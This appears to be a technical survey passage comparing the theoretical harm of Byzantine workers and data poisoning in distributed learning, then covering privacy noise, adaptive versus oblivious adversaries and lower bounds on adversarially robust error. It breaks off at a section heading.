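Let a be the final parameter when the pivot holds 0, and b the final parameter when it holds −C. On new data, the pivot's expected loss is −Cθ/2, because its next example is equally likely to be 0 or −C. Its training loss is 0 in the first case and −Cb in the second. New data therefore cost the pivot −Ca/2 more than its training data in the first case, and Cb/2 more in the second. The other honest workers contribute nothing, since their data never change. Averaging over the two cases and the n − f honest workers gives

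generalisation error = C(b − a) / (4(n − f))

At the worst test point, the losses of the two models differ by C|b − a|, so the size of the generalisation error is exactly C|b − a| / (4(n − f)). This equality holds for any learner and under either threat model, so the attacker that can make the two models differ more also causes more generalisation error.

Dividing by 4(n − f) makes the effect small in absolute terms. With 100 honest workers, the generalisation error is 1/400 of the instability, because only one worker's data are random. The lemma also covers only one example per worker. With more examples per worker, two random training sets usually differ in several examples, and the equality no longer follows.

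### Generalisation error and test loss can part ways

A three-worker example shows how the two attackers compare. Let C and the step size be 1, and let training run for five steps. Worker 1 is the pivot, worker 2 always holds 0.9, and worker 3 misbehaves. SMEA averages the closest pair of gradients.

A poisoner who wants the largest generalisation error should hold −1. If worker 1 also holds −1, SMEA outputs −1 and θ ends at 5. If worker 1 holds 0, SMEA pairs it with worker 2 and outputs 0.45, so θ ends at −2.25. The generalisation error is (5 + 2.25)/8, or about 0.91.

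A Byzantine worker can wait to see what worker 1 sends. If worker 1 sends −1, the attacker sends a number just above −2.9, which brings SMEA's output close to −1.95 and θ close to 9.75. If worker 1 sends 0, the attacker sends a number just below 1.8, pairs with worker 2 and brings θ close to −6.75. The generalisation error is then almost 16.5/8, or 2.06.

The table also shows the average losses on honest training data and on new data, and includes attacks designed to maximize test loss instead. Losses can be negative because the loss function is linear.

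| Attack | Training loss | Test loss | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, honest workers only | −0.51 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, aimed at generalisation error | −0.63 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Byzantine, aimed at generalisation error | −1.76 | 0.30 | 2.06 |
| Poisoning, aimed at test loss | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Byzantine, aimed at test loss | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.94 |

When both attackers try to increase generalisation error, the Byzantine attacker causes more than twice as much, but the test losses are almost equal. Nearly all of the extra generalisation error comes from a lower training loss. The Byzantine attacker can raise the test loss more, 1.20 against 0.70, but needs a different attack.

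The theorem therefore does not show how much more test error a Byzantine attacker can cause, even for its own construction. A linear loss with unrestricted parameters usually has no lowest value, and the optimisation error and excess risk are then undefined.

### How large is the proved gap?

Boudou and colleagues' theorem states that the ratio of the Byzantine generalisation error to that of any poisoning attack is at least of order

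(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

This is the Byzantine stability term √(f/(n − 2f)) divided by the poisoning term f/(n − f). It covers unknown poisoning attacks because the upper bound on instability under poisoning holds for every poisoned data set.

"At least of order" leaves out a constant that matters here, but the proofs give explicit numbers that we can compare directly. If each worker has one example and we omit the factors common to both expressions, the published Byzantine attack achieves 1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f)) + 1/(n − f), while no poisoning attack exceeds 2(f + 1)/(n − f).

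| Workers n | Misbehaving f | Factor in the theorem | Ratio guaranteed by the explicit constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 50 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 22.4 | 6.1 |

A factor of 3.0 in the theorem corresponds to a guaranteed increase of only about 20%. The true ratio may be higher, because the published attack on SMEA is not as strong as it could be.

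### The simulation

Boudou and colleagues also simulated the construction with 15 workers, one example each, five training steps and one to seven misbehaving workers. The poisoning attack came close to its theoretical limit. With five poisoned workers, for instance, it produced a generalisation error of 0.127, and no poisoning attack could exceed 0.150.

The simulated Byzantine workers read the pivot's first message to find out which training set they face. They then send the largest number that SMEA will still select for one training set, and the smallest for the other. For each f, the researchers chose which workers were Byzantine to make the honest gradients vary as much as possible, because a higher variance lets the attackers send more extreme numbers that SMEA will still select.

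This attack caused much more generalisation error than poisoning for every number of attackers f, including f < 5, where the theorem does not apply. Its error grew with f, and from f = 5 upwards it also exceeded the proved lower bound, which is 0.200 at f = 5.

The simulation uses the same artificial data as the proof. It is good evidence that the proof's constants are pessimistic about what Byzantine attackers can do, but it doesn't show how often real data sets resemble the artificial data.

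### How far does the separation reach?

As with stability, the factor grows without limit only as f approaches n/2, an extreme case in which almost half the workers are hostile. When 40% of the workers misbehave, the factor is 2.1 whether there are a hundred workers or a hundred thousand.

When fewer than a third of workers misbehave, the proved instability is of the same order under both threat models, but not equal. Suppose 20 of 100 workers misbehave and each worker has one example. In units of γC²T, the Byzantine attack in the proof can cause an instability of about 0.68, while poisoning can cause at most 0.53. By the lemma, the generalisation errors differ by the same ratio, about 1.3. If Boudou and colleagues' conjecture about this range is right, the gap is never more than a constant factor.

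The result also depends on the learner. In the construction, the gap grows as f approaches n/2 because SMEA can output a vector longer than C, the maximum length of an honest gradient. A server that knew C could shorten any such output to length C. This would never move the output further from the honest average, which is also no longer than C. Each step would then move the parameters by at most γC, so two runs could end at most 2γCT apart, and the instability could not exceed 2γC²T under any attack. When f is at least n/3, poisoning alone can cause a quarter of this bound. The two threat models would therefore differ in stability by at most a factor of four, however close f came to n/2.

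Boudou and colleagues suggest capping the length of the output, but they have not analysed how the adaptive clipping method they have in mind would affect stability. Their theorem covers only SMEA, so it does not show that the best learner under Byzantine failures must generalise worse than the best learner under poisoning.

They expect the separation to hold more widely, and their reasons vary in strength:

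- **Other aggregation rules.** The upper bounds already reach beyond SMEA, and the researchers say that they derived a similar poisoning bound for the trimmed mean but left it out of the paper. The attacks in the lower bounds are built for SMEA. They should carry over to a related, cheaper filter that also selects vectors by their variance, but the trimmed mean would need new attacks.
- **Momentum.** This common method adds a share of the previous step to each new one. The same techniques give a √κ term under Byzantine failures and f/(n − f) under poisoning, but these are again upper bounds.
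- **Several local steps between messages.** The researchers see no reason why the conclusion would change, but they have not worked it out.
- **Non-convex losses.** Here too they have only upper bounds.

For strongly convex losses, the paper also bounds the total excess risk by combining stability with an existing optimisation bound. The poisoning bound contains the term f/(n − 2f), and the Byzantine bound has √κ in its place. With one misbehaving worker in ten, these terms are 0.125 and 0.75. This is the closest the paper comes to comparing test error itself, but a sixfold difference between terms in two upper bounds may come entirely from the method of proof.

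Boudou and colleagues conclude that weak poisoning attacks cannot be the only explanation for the gap seen in experiments. That goes further than their theorem, which shows that an inherent gap exists for some distributions but doesn't show that it contributed to the gap in those experiments. The experiments used real data with many examples per worker, most of them trained neural networks, and they had too few attackers for the theorem to apply. Boudou and colleagues make a more careful claim in their lay summary for the conference, where they describe Byzantine attackers as "more destructive to an AI's performance guarantees".

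### Differences between workers' data

Uniform stability gives full weight to rare near-ties between groups of workers. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) instead uses on-average stability, which is the average squared distance between the models trained before and after a fresh draw from the same distribution replaces one honest example. This average weights data sets by how likely they are to occur, so rare near-ties count for less.

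Their setting has no central server. Each agent trains its own model, exchanges it with its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives with a robust rule. For strongly convex losses, with N honest agents holding Z examples each, most of their bound on generalisation error shrinks in proportion to 1/(NZ). Byzantine agents add a term of order

(4ρ²N + χ²)(σ² + δ²)

Here ρ measures how far the robust rule can deviate from a weighted average of honest models, and χ measures how unequally that average weights the honest agents. The noise from training on single random examples is σ², and δ² measures how much the honest agents' gradients differ.

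The extra term does not contain Z, so more data per agent would not remove it. The attackers' terms in Boudou and colleagues' stability bounds also do not depend on the number of examples. But the extra term is part of an upper bound, so it does not prove that the harm persists with unlimited data. The bound also mixes the two kinds of error, because its derivation limits generalisation error by on-average stability plus a multiple of the training loss, which Byzantine agents can keep above zero. Some of the extra term may therefore reflect a poor fit to the training data.

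Ye and colleagues emphasise the role of δ², which measures the differences between agents. The σ² term remains even when all agents draw from one distribution, so more similar data lower the bound, but not to zero.

The separation also depends on how much the honest workers' gradients differ. Boudou and colleagues give a version of their Byzantine bound that replaces C with a measure of this variation. Every poisoning attack is also a Byzantine attack, so the bound applies to both, and neither attacker can cause much instability when the honest gradients are nearly alike. The proved separation relies on honest workers whose gradients differ about as much as the loss allows.

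Ye and colleagues measured generalisation error as the difference between test loss and training loss, which accuracy tables cannot show. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST digits with ten agents, two of them Byzantine, and varied how unevenly the digits were spread across the agents. They tested three robust rules against four attacks: random numbers, copies of one honest agent's messages, A Little Is Enough and sign flipping.

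Generalisation error tended to rise as the data was split more unevenly among agents. On a very uneven split, it was much larger with Byzantine agents than without them. An honest agent training alone did even worse because, although it avoided the attackers, it saw only its own narrow selection of digits. According to the paper's bounds, training alone is better than cooperating when all agents have the same distribution and plenty of data, because an agent then gains little from cooperating and exposes itself to attack.

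The copying attack, like Mimic, is close to data poisoning, but Ye and colleagues treat it as another Byzantine attack and do not compare the threat models. Their experiments are evidence that attackers can worsen generalisation on real data, but not that Byzantine attackers worsen it more than poisoners do.

### Adding noise to the gradients

Honest workers can add random noise to their gradients to protect their data. In ordinary training, this noise tends to improve generalisation because it makes the model depend less on any one example. A follow-up by the same team, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026), found that under Byzantine failures a little noise makes the worst case worse, while a lot makes it better.

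Their lower bound for weak noise applies when fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, the range that the earlier theorem leaves out. It contains the familiar f/(n − 2f) and a further term that grows with the noise, since noisier honest gradients make the attackers harder to detect. The paper deals only with Byzantine failures, so it does not extend the comparison with poisoning. According to the paper, the attack needs a reliable way to tell whether a particular example is in an honest worker's data. Once the noise is strong enough to hide this, the attackers can no longer choose their messages accordingly, and more noise reduces the generalisation error. The team reports that its experiments support this pattern.

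## Which extra powers of a Byzantine attacker cause the extra harm?

A Byzantine attacker has three powers that a data poisoner lacks: sending messages larger than any real gradient, reacting during training, and observing the honest workers' messages. Message size accounts for the harm that grows without limit as the attackers approach half of the workers. If message size is capped, the other two powers can at most double the upper bound on instability that Boudou and colleagues proved for data poisoning under SMEA.

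Boudou and colleagues attribute the gap to Byzantine updates being "arbitrary and adaptive", but they do not measure how much each property contributes. Their three-worker example is small enough to separate the two contributions.

### Size and reaction in the three-worker example

In this example, the honest workers send 1 and −1, and changing one of ten data points turns the 1 into 0.9. SMEA averages the closest pair of values. The figures below are hand calculations from this setup, not results from the paper.

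Suppose the attacker sends 2.95 in every round. On the original data, 2.95 is 1.95 away from 1, while the honest gradients are 2 apart, so SMEA averages 1 and 2.95 and outputs 1.975. After the change, 2.95 is 2.05 away from 0.9, while the honest gradients are only 1.9 apart, so SMEA averages the honest gradients and outputs −0.05. The output moves by more than 2 even though the attacker does not react to the change.

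An attacker who can react to the change in the data, but cannot send numbers above 1 in absolute value, does about as well. It sends 1 on the original data and −1 after the change, which moves the output from 1 to −1. An attacker who can both react and send larger numbers sends 2.95 and then −2.85, which moves the output from 1.975 to −1.925.

The table gives the distance between the two models after five steps. The last column gives the largest distance each kind of attacker could cause with this loss, whatever data the honest workers held.

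| Attacker | Output, original data | Output, one example changed | Distance after five steps | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, capped at 1 | −0.5125 | 0.4375 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| Fixed message, no cap | 1.975 | −0.05 | 10.125 | 10.5 |
| Reacting, capped at 1 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Reacting, no cap | 1.975 | −1.925 | 19.5 | 19.75 to 20.5 |

With this loss, a fixed message capped at 1 is the same as data poisoning. Either extra power alone nearly doubles the poisoning limit, and having both nearly doubles it again.

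### Why the growth near one half comes from message size

With more workers, the two powers no longer contribute equally. If no message is longer than C, SMEA's output cannot be longer than C either, because it is an average of messages. Two runs can then end at most 2γCT apart, however many attackers there are, just as with a cap on the output itself. The growth near f = n/2 must therefore come from message size.

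The argument that limits poisoning also gives a sharper bound here. SMEA leaves out f workers in each run, so it selects at least n − 3f honest workers in both. For convex losses, the gradients of these shared workers do not push the models apart, except through the changed example. That leaves at most 2f other messages in each run, none longer than C. Adding up their effects as before shows that the instability is at most

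2γC²T · [2f/(n − f) + s]

where s is again 1/((n − f)m). The poisoning bound has f/(n − f) in place of 2f/(n − f). Capping messages therefore leaves at most a constant factor between the two threat models for every f below n/2.

Attackers that send large messages, by contrast, can exceed the poisoning limit without reacting to the honest workers. Suppose there are 15 workers with ten examples each, and seven of the workers are Byzantine. Four honest workers send 1, four send −1, and the attackers send 4 in every round. SMEA selects the seven attackers and one honest worker that sends 1, and outputs 3.625. If changing one example lowers an honest gradient from 1 to 0.9, the eight honest values become slightly less spread out than the group SMEA had selected. SMEA then selects the honest workers instead and outputs −0.0125. The output moves by about 3.64, whereas a poisoning attack could move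 it by at most 1.775.

However, a fixed message works only when the data are close to a tie. In the three-worker example, the message must lie between 2.8 and 3 when each worker has ten examples, and between 2.998 and 3 when each has a thousand, so the attacker would need to know the honest gradients that precisely in advance. An attacker who reacts needs only a way to notice the change, even when the data are not close to a tie, so reaction may matter more in practice than these worst cases suggest.

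### What observation adds

An attacker who reads the honest messages knows immediately which data set it faces. But the server also sends the updated parameters to every worker, so an attacker who sees only those can infer what SMEA did in the previous round. In the three-worker example, it could send 2.95 in the first round. If θ then falls by 1.975, the data are the original ones, and if θ rises by 0.05, the example has changed. The attacker can react from the second round onwards, so the models end 17.625 apart instead of 19.5.

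Observation therefore saves the attacker only one round here. It helps more when the evidence is noisy, for example when honest workers add random noise to their gradients for privacy.

### Privacy noise

In their July 2026 paper on privacy, Boudou and colleagues study workers who add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each gradient. The aim is local differential privacy: replacing one of a worker's examples may change the probability of any set of messages from that worker by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. Over T rounds, the noise they use for this is

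σ = 2C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

In the one-parameter version of their attack, every honest example is 0, except for a single example equal to C in one of the two data sets. The attack has two phases. In the first, the attackers behave harmlessly for a share of the rounds and average the messages of the worker that may hold this example. The average should be near C/m if the example is present and near 0 if it is not. Guessing from such evidence whether an example is in the training data is called membership inference.

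For the remaining rounds, all the attackers send the same number, whose sign depends on their guess and whose size is proportional to σ. SMEA selects the attackers' messages because they are identical, while noise spreads out the honest ones. Without noise, the honest messages in this construction would be almost identical, and the attackers could hardly move the output.

Noise therefore gives the attackers more room but also makes their guess less reliable. Under strong noise, the guess is little better than chance.

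For convex losses and a model with d parameters, the upper bound on instability is, up to constant factors,

2γC²T · [s + √κ + √κ · (σ/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f))]

In the weak-noise range, the attack against SMEA achieves at least the order of

γC²T · [s + f/(n − 2f) + √(f/(n − 2f)) · (σ/C) · (1 + √(d/(n − f)))]

when fewer than a third of the workers misbehave. The last term contains the square root that the team could previously prove only for f ≥ n/3, so noise gives a smaller group of attackers an advantage it was not known to have. The proof also requires the share of attackers to stay above a fixed minimum, and d/(n − f) to stay within a fixed range. The paper states a larger bound for f ≥ n/3 as well, but its theorem for many parameters assumes f/(n − f) < 1/2, which excludes that case. The one-parameter proof does cover it.

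Under strong noise, differential privacy alone gives a smaller upper bound on the instability. If the loss never exceeds ℓ, this bound is ℓ(e^ε − 1 + δ), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The harm stops rising and starts to fall when σ is on the order of C√T/m, ignoring the dependence on δ. It eventually falls because the loss is bounded. With an unbounded linear loss, the force of the attack would grow like σ while its chance of success shrank like 1/σ, and the two effects would cancel.

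The protection also depends on what the attackers can observe. If they know the random seeds that generate the honest workers' noise, they can subtract that noise and identify the data set in the first round. The noise still makes the honest messages look spread out to the server.

### Experiments with privacy noise

The team tested the predicted rise and fall with seven participants, giving each honest one 200 examples. In most runs, one participant was Byzantine and used an optimised form of inner product manipulation, which searches in every round for the most damaging message that SMEA will still accept. The team varied the noise from one-eighth of a base level to 32 times that level and measured test loss on 10,000 held-out examples.

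For logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST digits, generalisation error grew about linearly under weak noise and fell under strong noise. On the synthetic data, the error was larger when the participants' data differed more, and it rose sharply when three of the seven participants were Byzantine. Under weak noise, generalisation error also grew with the number of parameters, but not at the square-root rate in the bounds. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs showed a broadly similar pattern that was harder to interpret. The theory does not cover this network because its loss is not convex.

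These experiments support the rise and fall better than they support the proposed mechanism. The attack does not involve inferring whether a particular example is present. Strong noise also tends to reduce generalisation error in ordinary training, so some of the fall would probably occur without an attacker. Individual runs varied so much that the researchers had to average over many data sets and noise draws, and SMEA requires so much computation that they had to keep the number of participants small.

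Lower generalisation error under strong noise does not necessarily mean lower test error, because noise also makes the training data harder to fit. According to the paper, practical privacy settings usually fall in the weak-noise range.

### Limiting what workers can send

The simplest defence is a norm limit, where the server shortens or rejects any message longer than C. By the calculation above, this removes the growth near one half, and the bound for capped Byzantine workers is at most twice the poisoning bound. The server must know C, which is possible for a linear classifier with inputs of limited size. For a neural network, the server has to choose a cap, and a low one will shorten honest gradients too. Shortened gradients may not behave like gradients of a convex loss, so the calculation doesn't cover them.

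Privacy noise makes the cap on message length harder to set. A gradient of length C, with noise of standard deviation σ added to each of its d coordinates, has a typical length of about √(C² + dσ²). With C = 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, this length is about 10. A cap loose enough to accept honest messages would then let attackers send vectors about ten times longer than any honest gradient before noise is added.

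Norm limits also do little against attacks such as A Little Is Enough, whose messages are of ordinary size.

Boudou and colleagues suggest a stricter defence based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each worker would commit to a data set before training, then prove that its examples lie within a permitted range and that each update is consistent with the committed data. A worker that passes these checks can neither invent an oversized message nor change its data in response to what it sees. In the three-worker example, this would cut the largest possible distance between the models from about 20 to 5.5.

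In stochastic training, the proof would also have to cover the random choice of examples. Otherwise a worker whose data set contains both 1s and −1s could react by choosing which to use in each round, which would raise the limit from 5.5 to 10.

Zero-knowledge proofs limit Byzantine workers to poisoning their data. The server still needs a robust aggregation rule, because the proofs do not show that the committed data are truthful.

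### Does seeing the data help an attacker in general?

A data poisoner could also gain from seeing the honest data. If the poisoner in the three-worker example could read that data before choosing its own, it could hold only 1s in one case and only −1s in the other. The models would then end 10 apart, as they do with the capped reacting attacker. The poisoner that Boudou and colleagues study cannot do this because it knows only the distributions behind the honest data.

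Learning theorists have compared attackers with different knowledge in a simpler setting, where the attacker corrupts one data set before learning begins. Here η is the share of examples the attacker can corrupt.

| Attacker | What it knows when it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the sample | The distribution that the examples come from, by up to η |
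| Malicious noise | The examples drawn so far | Each example with probability η, at random |
| Nasty noise | The whole sample | About a share η of the examples, which it chooses |

An adaptive attacker sees the sample before acting, so nasty noise is an adaptive attack. Other versions limit the attacker to adding examples or to removing them.

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) proved that adaptive attackers are effectively equivalent to oblivious ones when the attacker can only add examples, and also when the algorithm uses the data only through estimated averages. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant extended the result to all algorithms and many kinds of corruption, provided the learner can collect more data.

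Their method is to draw a larger sample, let the attacker corrupt it, and run the original algorithm on a random subset. The attacker cannot tailor its changes to the examples that the algorithm will use, because the learner picks them afterwards. If the original algorithm needs n examples, the larger sample needs at most the order of

n⁴ (ln k)² / τ⁴

where k is the number of values the attacker can turn an example into, and τ is the permitted difference in the algorithm's probability of success. The result therefore concerns the number of samples. The new algorithm is also efficient if the old one was.

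A coin example shows why the equivalence is plausible. Suppose the sample consists of fair coin tosses and the attacker can change half of them. An adaptive attacker can turn over the coins that show the rarer side, so that the sample is all heads or all tails with equal probability. An oblivious attacker must choose one distribution in advance, so it cannot reproduce this mixture, but it can choose all heads or all tails. At least one of these is at least as harmful as the mixture, because the harm from a mixture is an average.

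Subsampling works because the attacker has finished before the learner makes its random choice. It does not carry over directly to distributed training, because a Byzantine worker can see the effect of one round and respond in the next.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the attacker is adaptive. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of M values from examples drawn uniformly from that subset. If an oblivious attacker removes examples, about √M examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, but against an adaptive attacker the learner needs about M. This is because repeated values help the learner estimate the subset's size, and an attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

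### Where adaptivity does make a difference

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a similar gap in a standard statistical problem. A tester receives bell-curve data in d dimensions and must decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Against an adaptive attacker who corrupts a share η of the data, the number of samples needed is about

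max(√d/α², dη²/α⁴)

If d is much larger than the other quantities, an oblivious attacker raises the number of samples required only to about dη³/α⁴. With 1% corruption, an adaptive attacker forces the tester to collect about a hundred times as many samples as an oblivious one does, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The difference remains even if the attacker can only add data.

This gap holds when computing time is unlimited. Canonne and colleagues give an efficient test that matches the sample size needed against an adaptive attacker, and evidence that efficient tests need that many samples even against an oblivious one. The gap is also absent when the task is to estimate the mean rather than test it. Keeping training data secret can therefore be a partial defence, but its value depends on the task and the available computation.

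For the simpler problem of testing between two distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that a test needs comparable numbers of samples against adaptive and oblivious attackers, after a small adjustment to the corruption rate.

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) show the largest possible gap in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*. They construct a class of distributions that a learner can estimate from finitely many samples when an oblivious attacker adds data. If the attacker is adaptive, no number of samples can keep the error within a constant multiple of the corruption rate. This does not contradict the general equivalence, because the sample size in that result depends on how many values an example can take, and Lechner and colleagues allow infinitely many. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived.

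Blanc and colleagues found that efficient algorithms can tolerate less nasty noise than malicious noise when the data distribution is fixed, but this gap has a different cause. Under Blanc and Valiant's equivalence, malicious noise is comparable to an oblivious attacker who only adds examples, and nasty noise is comparable to one who can also remove chosen kinds of clean examples. The extra harm therefore comes from choosing which clean examples to remove, rather than from seeing the sample.

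In Blanc and colleagues' construction, the algorithm that tolerates more malicious noise looks for pairs of examples with the same input but opposite labels. At least one example in each pair must come from the attacker, so the algorithm learns something about the attack. Algorithms that ignore such pairs lack this information, which helps explain why the gap is much smaller for them.

Malicious and nasty noise also differ in the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, even with unlimited computation. For rules that make no random choices, this error is generally η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, where η is the noise rate. When η is 10%, these are about 11% and 20%.

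## How much error do small changes to test inputs force on any learner?

Nobody has proved that small changes to test inputs must cause much error on standard image data sets. The proved minimum error is often zero, while the best classifiers still get about a quarter of attacked images wrong on CIFAR-10. However, theory shows that a learner may need far more data to withstand such changes than to classify unaltered inputs.

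### Robust test error

An evasion attacker takes a test input x with label y and replaces it with some x′ within a distance ε. The robust test error of a classifier f is the probability that at least one permitted replacement fools it:

robust test error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ]

This is the most error that evasion can cause for the classifier f, so the error any real attack causes is a lower bound on it.

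Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one colour value of one pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common benchmark for CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ∞ distance of up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

Robust test error can stay high for two reasons, whatever learner is used. Small changes may make inputs from different classes identical, in which case some error remains even if the learner knows the whole distribution. Or a good classifier may exist, but finding it may take more training data than the learner has.

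### The data cost in a simple model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the data cost in a model with two classes and d coordinates. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate

The centre of the positive class is a vector θ that the learner does not know. Its length is about √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. The noise σ is of order d^(1/4), much larger than the signal in any one coordinate. But the signal adds up over many coordinates, so if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the learner can reach an ordinary test error of 1% from a single training example.

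Small ℓ∞ changes make the problem much harder. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate the theorem with n₀ for the number of examples that ordinary learning needs to do clearly better than chance. If the number of training examples n satisfies

n ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 ln d)

then every learner has an expected robust test error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). An error of one half is no better than giving every input the same label.

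With n₀ = 1, d = 10⁸ and ε just under ½, σ is 100, and a learner trained on one example has an ordinary error of about 16%. In the bound, ε²√d is about 2,500 and 8 ln d is about 147, so the limit is about 2,500/147, or 17 examples. With 16 examples, no learner can do noticeably better than chance against the attacker. A learner that averages 10,000 examples, each multiplied by its label, has almost no robust error.

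The learner needs more data because its weights are noisy. Suppose it uses that average as its weights w and predicts the sign of w · x. The attacker does the most damage by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, a typical weight is about 80 in size and is nearly all noise. The attack then lowers the score by about 40 per coordinate, while the signal adds only 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and the signal starts to add more than the attack removes at around 2,000 examples.

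For a fixed ε, robust learning in this model therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring logarithmic factors. This error would disappear with unlimited data. If every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, a learner who knows θ can separate the classes even after the attack, because the shifted centres are still 50 standard deviations from the boundary.

### One fixed change for each class

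The proof of the lower bound uses a simple attack. Suppose θ is drawn at random from a bell curve. After n training examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector z. Given the training data, a new positive example has a bell-curve distribution centred on z, and a new negative example has the same distribution centred on −z. The attacker subtracts z from every positive example and adds z to every negative one. Both classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

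The threat model permits this attack if no coordinate of z is larger than ε. In the numerical example, the coordinates of z have a standard deviation of only 0.04 after 16 training examples, because the data are so noisy that the best estimate stays close to zero. The largest of 10⁸ such coordinates is about six standard deviations, or 0.24, which is well under ½.

The attacker needs to know z, which comes from the training data, but does not need to see the classifier. The same two shifts work against every learner and on every test input, so the harm in this model doesn't depend on searching for weak points in a particular classifier.

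### How far the data cost reaches

The bound averages over all possible centres θ. A learner with good prior information about θ could need fewer examples, and real images may be less noisy than the model assumes.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a kind of data for which robustness need not require extra examples. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only a single example.

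MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so a similar trick should work on them. When Schmidt and colleagues put a thresholding layer at the front of a network, the network needed far fewer digits to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Their experiments also showed that robustness on the training images need not carry over to new ones. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images when they were unaltered. More training data helped in their other experiments, including those on SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As the SVHN training set grew, ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

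The extra data do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues analysed self-training, in which a learner trains on a few labelled examples, uses the result to guess labels for many unlabelled ones, and trains again on those guesses. In the bell-curve model, n₀ labelled examples and 288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%. For the numbers above, that is one labelled example and about 720,000 unlabelled ones. Because the guesses are right more often than wrong, the learner can still find the direction of θ by averaging them.

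The method also worked on photographs. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for a leading method that used only the labelled images. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

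### A bound on complexity is weaker than a bound on error

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, looked for a data requirement that does not depend on a particular distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on a training set. A rich class can match almost any labels, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of a good fit to new data.

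Yin and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the complexity under attack is never lower than the ordinary complexity. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the learner limits only the Euclidean length of the weight vector, this sum can be √d times that length, where d is the number of coordinates, so the complexity grows with d. Limiting the sum removes this growth, and in their experiments a penalty on the sum reduced the gap between training and test error under attack.

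A lower bound on complexity doesn't force any error on a learner. High complexity means that some classifier in the class can do much better on the training data than on new data, but training may choose a different classifier. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is stronger because it puts a lower bound on the error of whatever classifier the learner chooses, but it holds only for their model of the data.

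### Error that remains with unlimited data

Suppose a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn either one into the picture halfway between them. A classifier must give that picture a single label, so the attack makes it misclassify at least one of the two.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. For a finite set of images, a computer pairs as many 3s as possible with 7s that lie within 2ε, using each image at most once. Each pair forces one error, and some classifier makes no other errors. With 2,000 images of each digit and 600 such pairs, the lowest possible robust error is 600/4,000, or 15%. For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way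 to move one distribution onto another.

To see what the formula implies for a learner, suppose the data in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The class centres are at 2 and −2 in one coordinate, and at 0.3 and −0.3 in each of 100 others. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.3 makes the 100 weak coordinates useless and moves the centres in the strong coordinate to 1.7 and −1.7.

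| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses every coordinate) | 0.02% | 17% |
| Best with an attacker (uses only the strong coordinate) | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The threat model forces an error of 4.5% on every learner, no matter how much data it has. The rest of the 17% error comes from a classifier that relies on weak coordinates. A classifier that avoids this extra error makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

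### The minimum for image data sets

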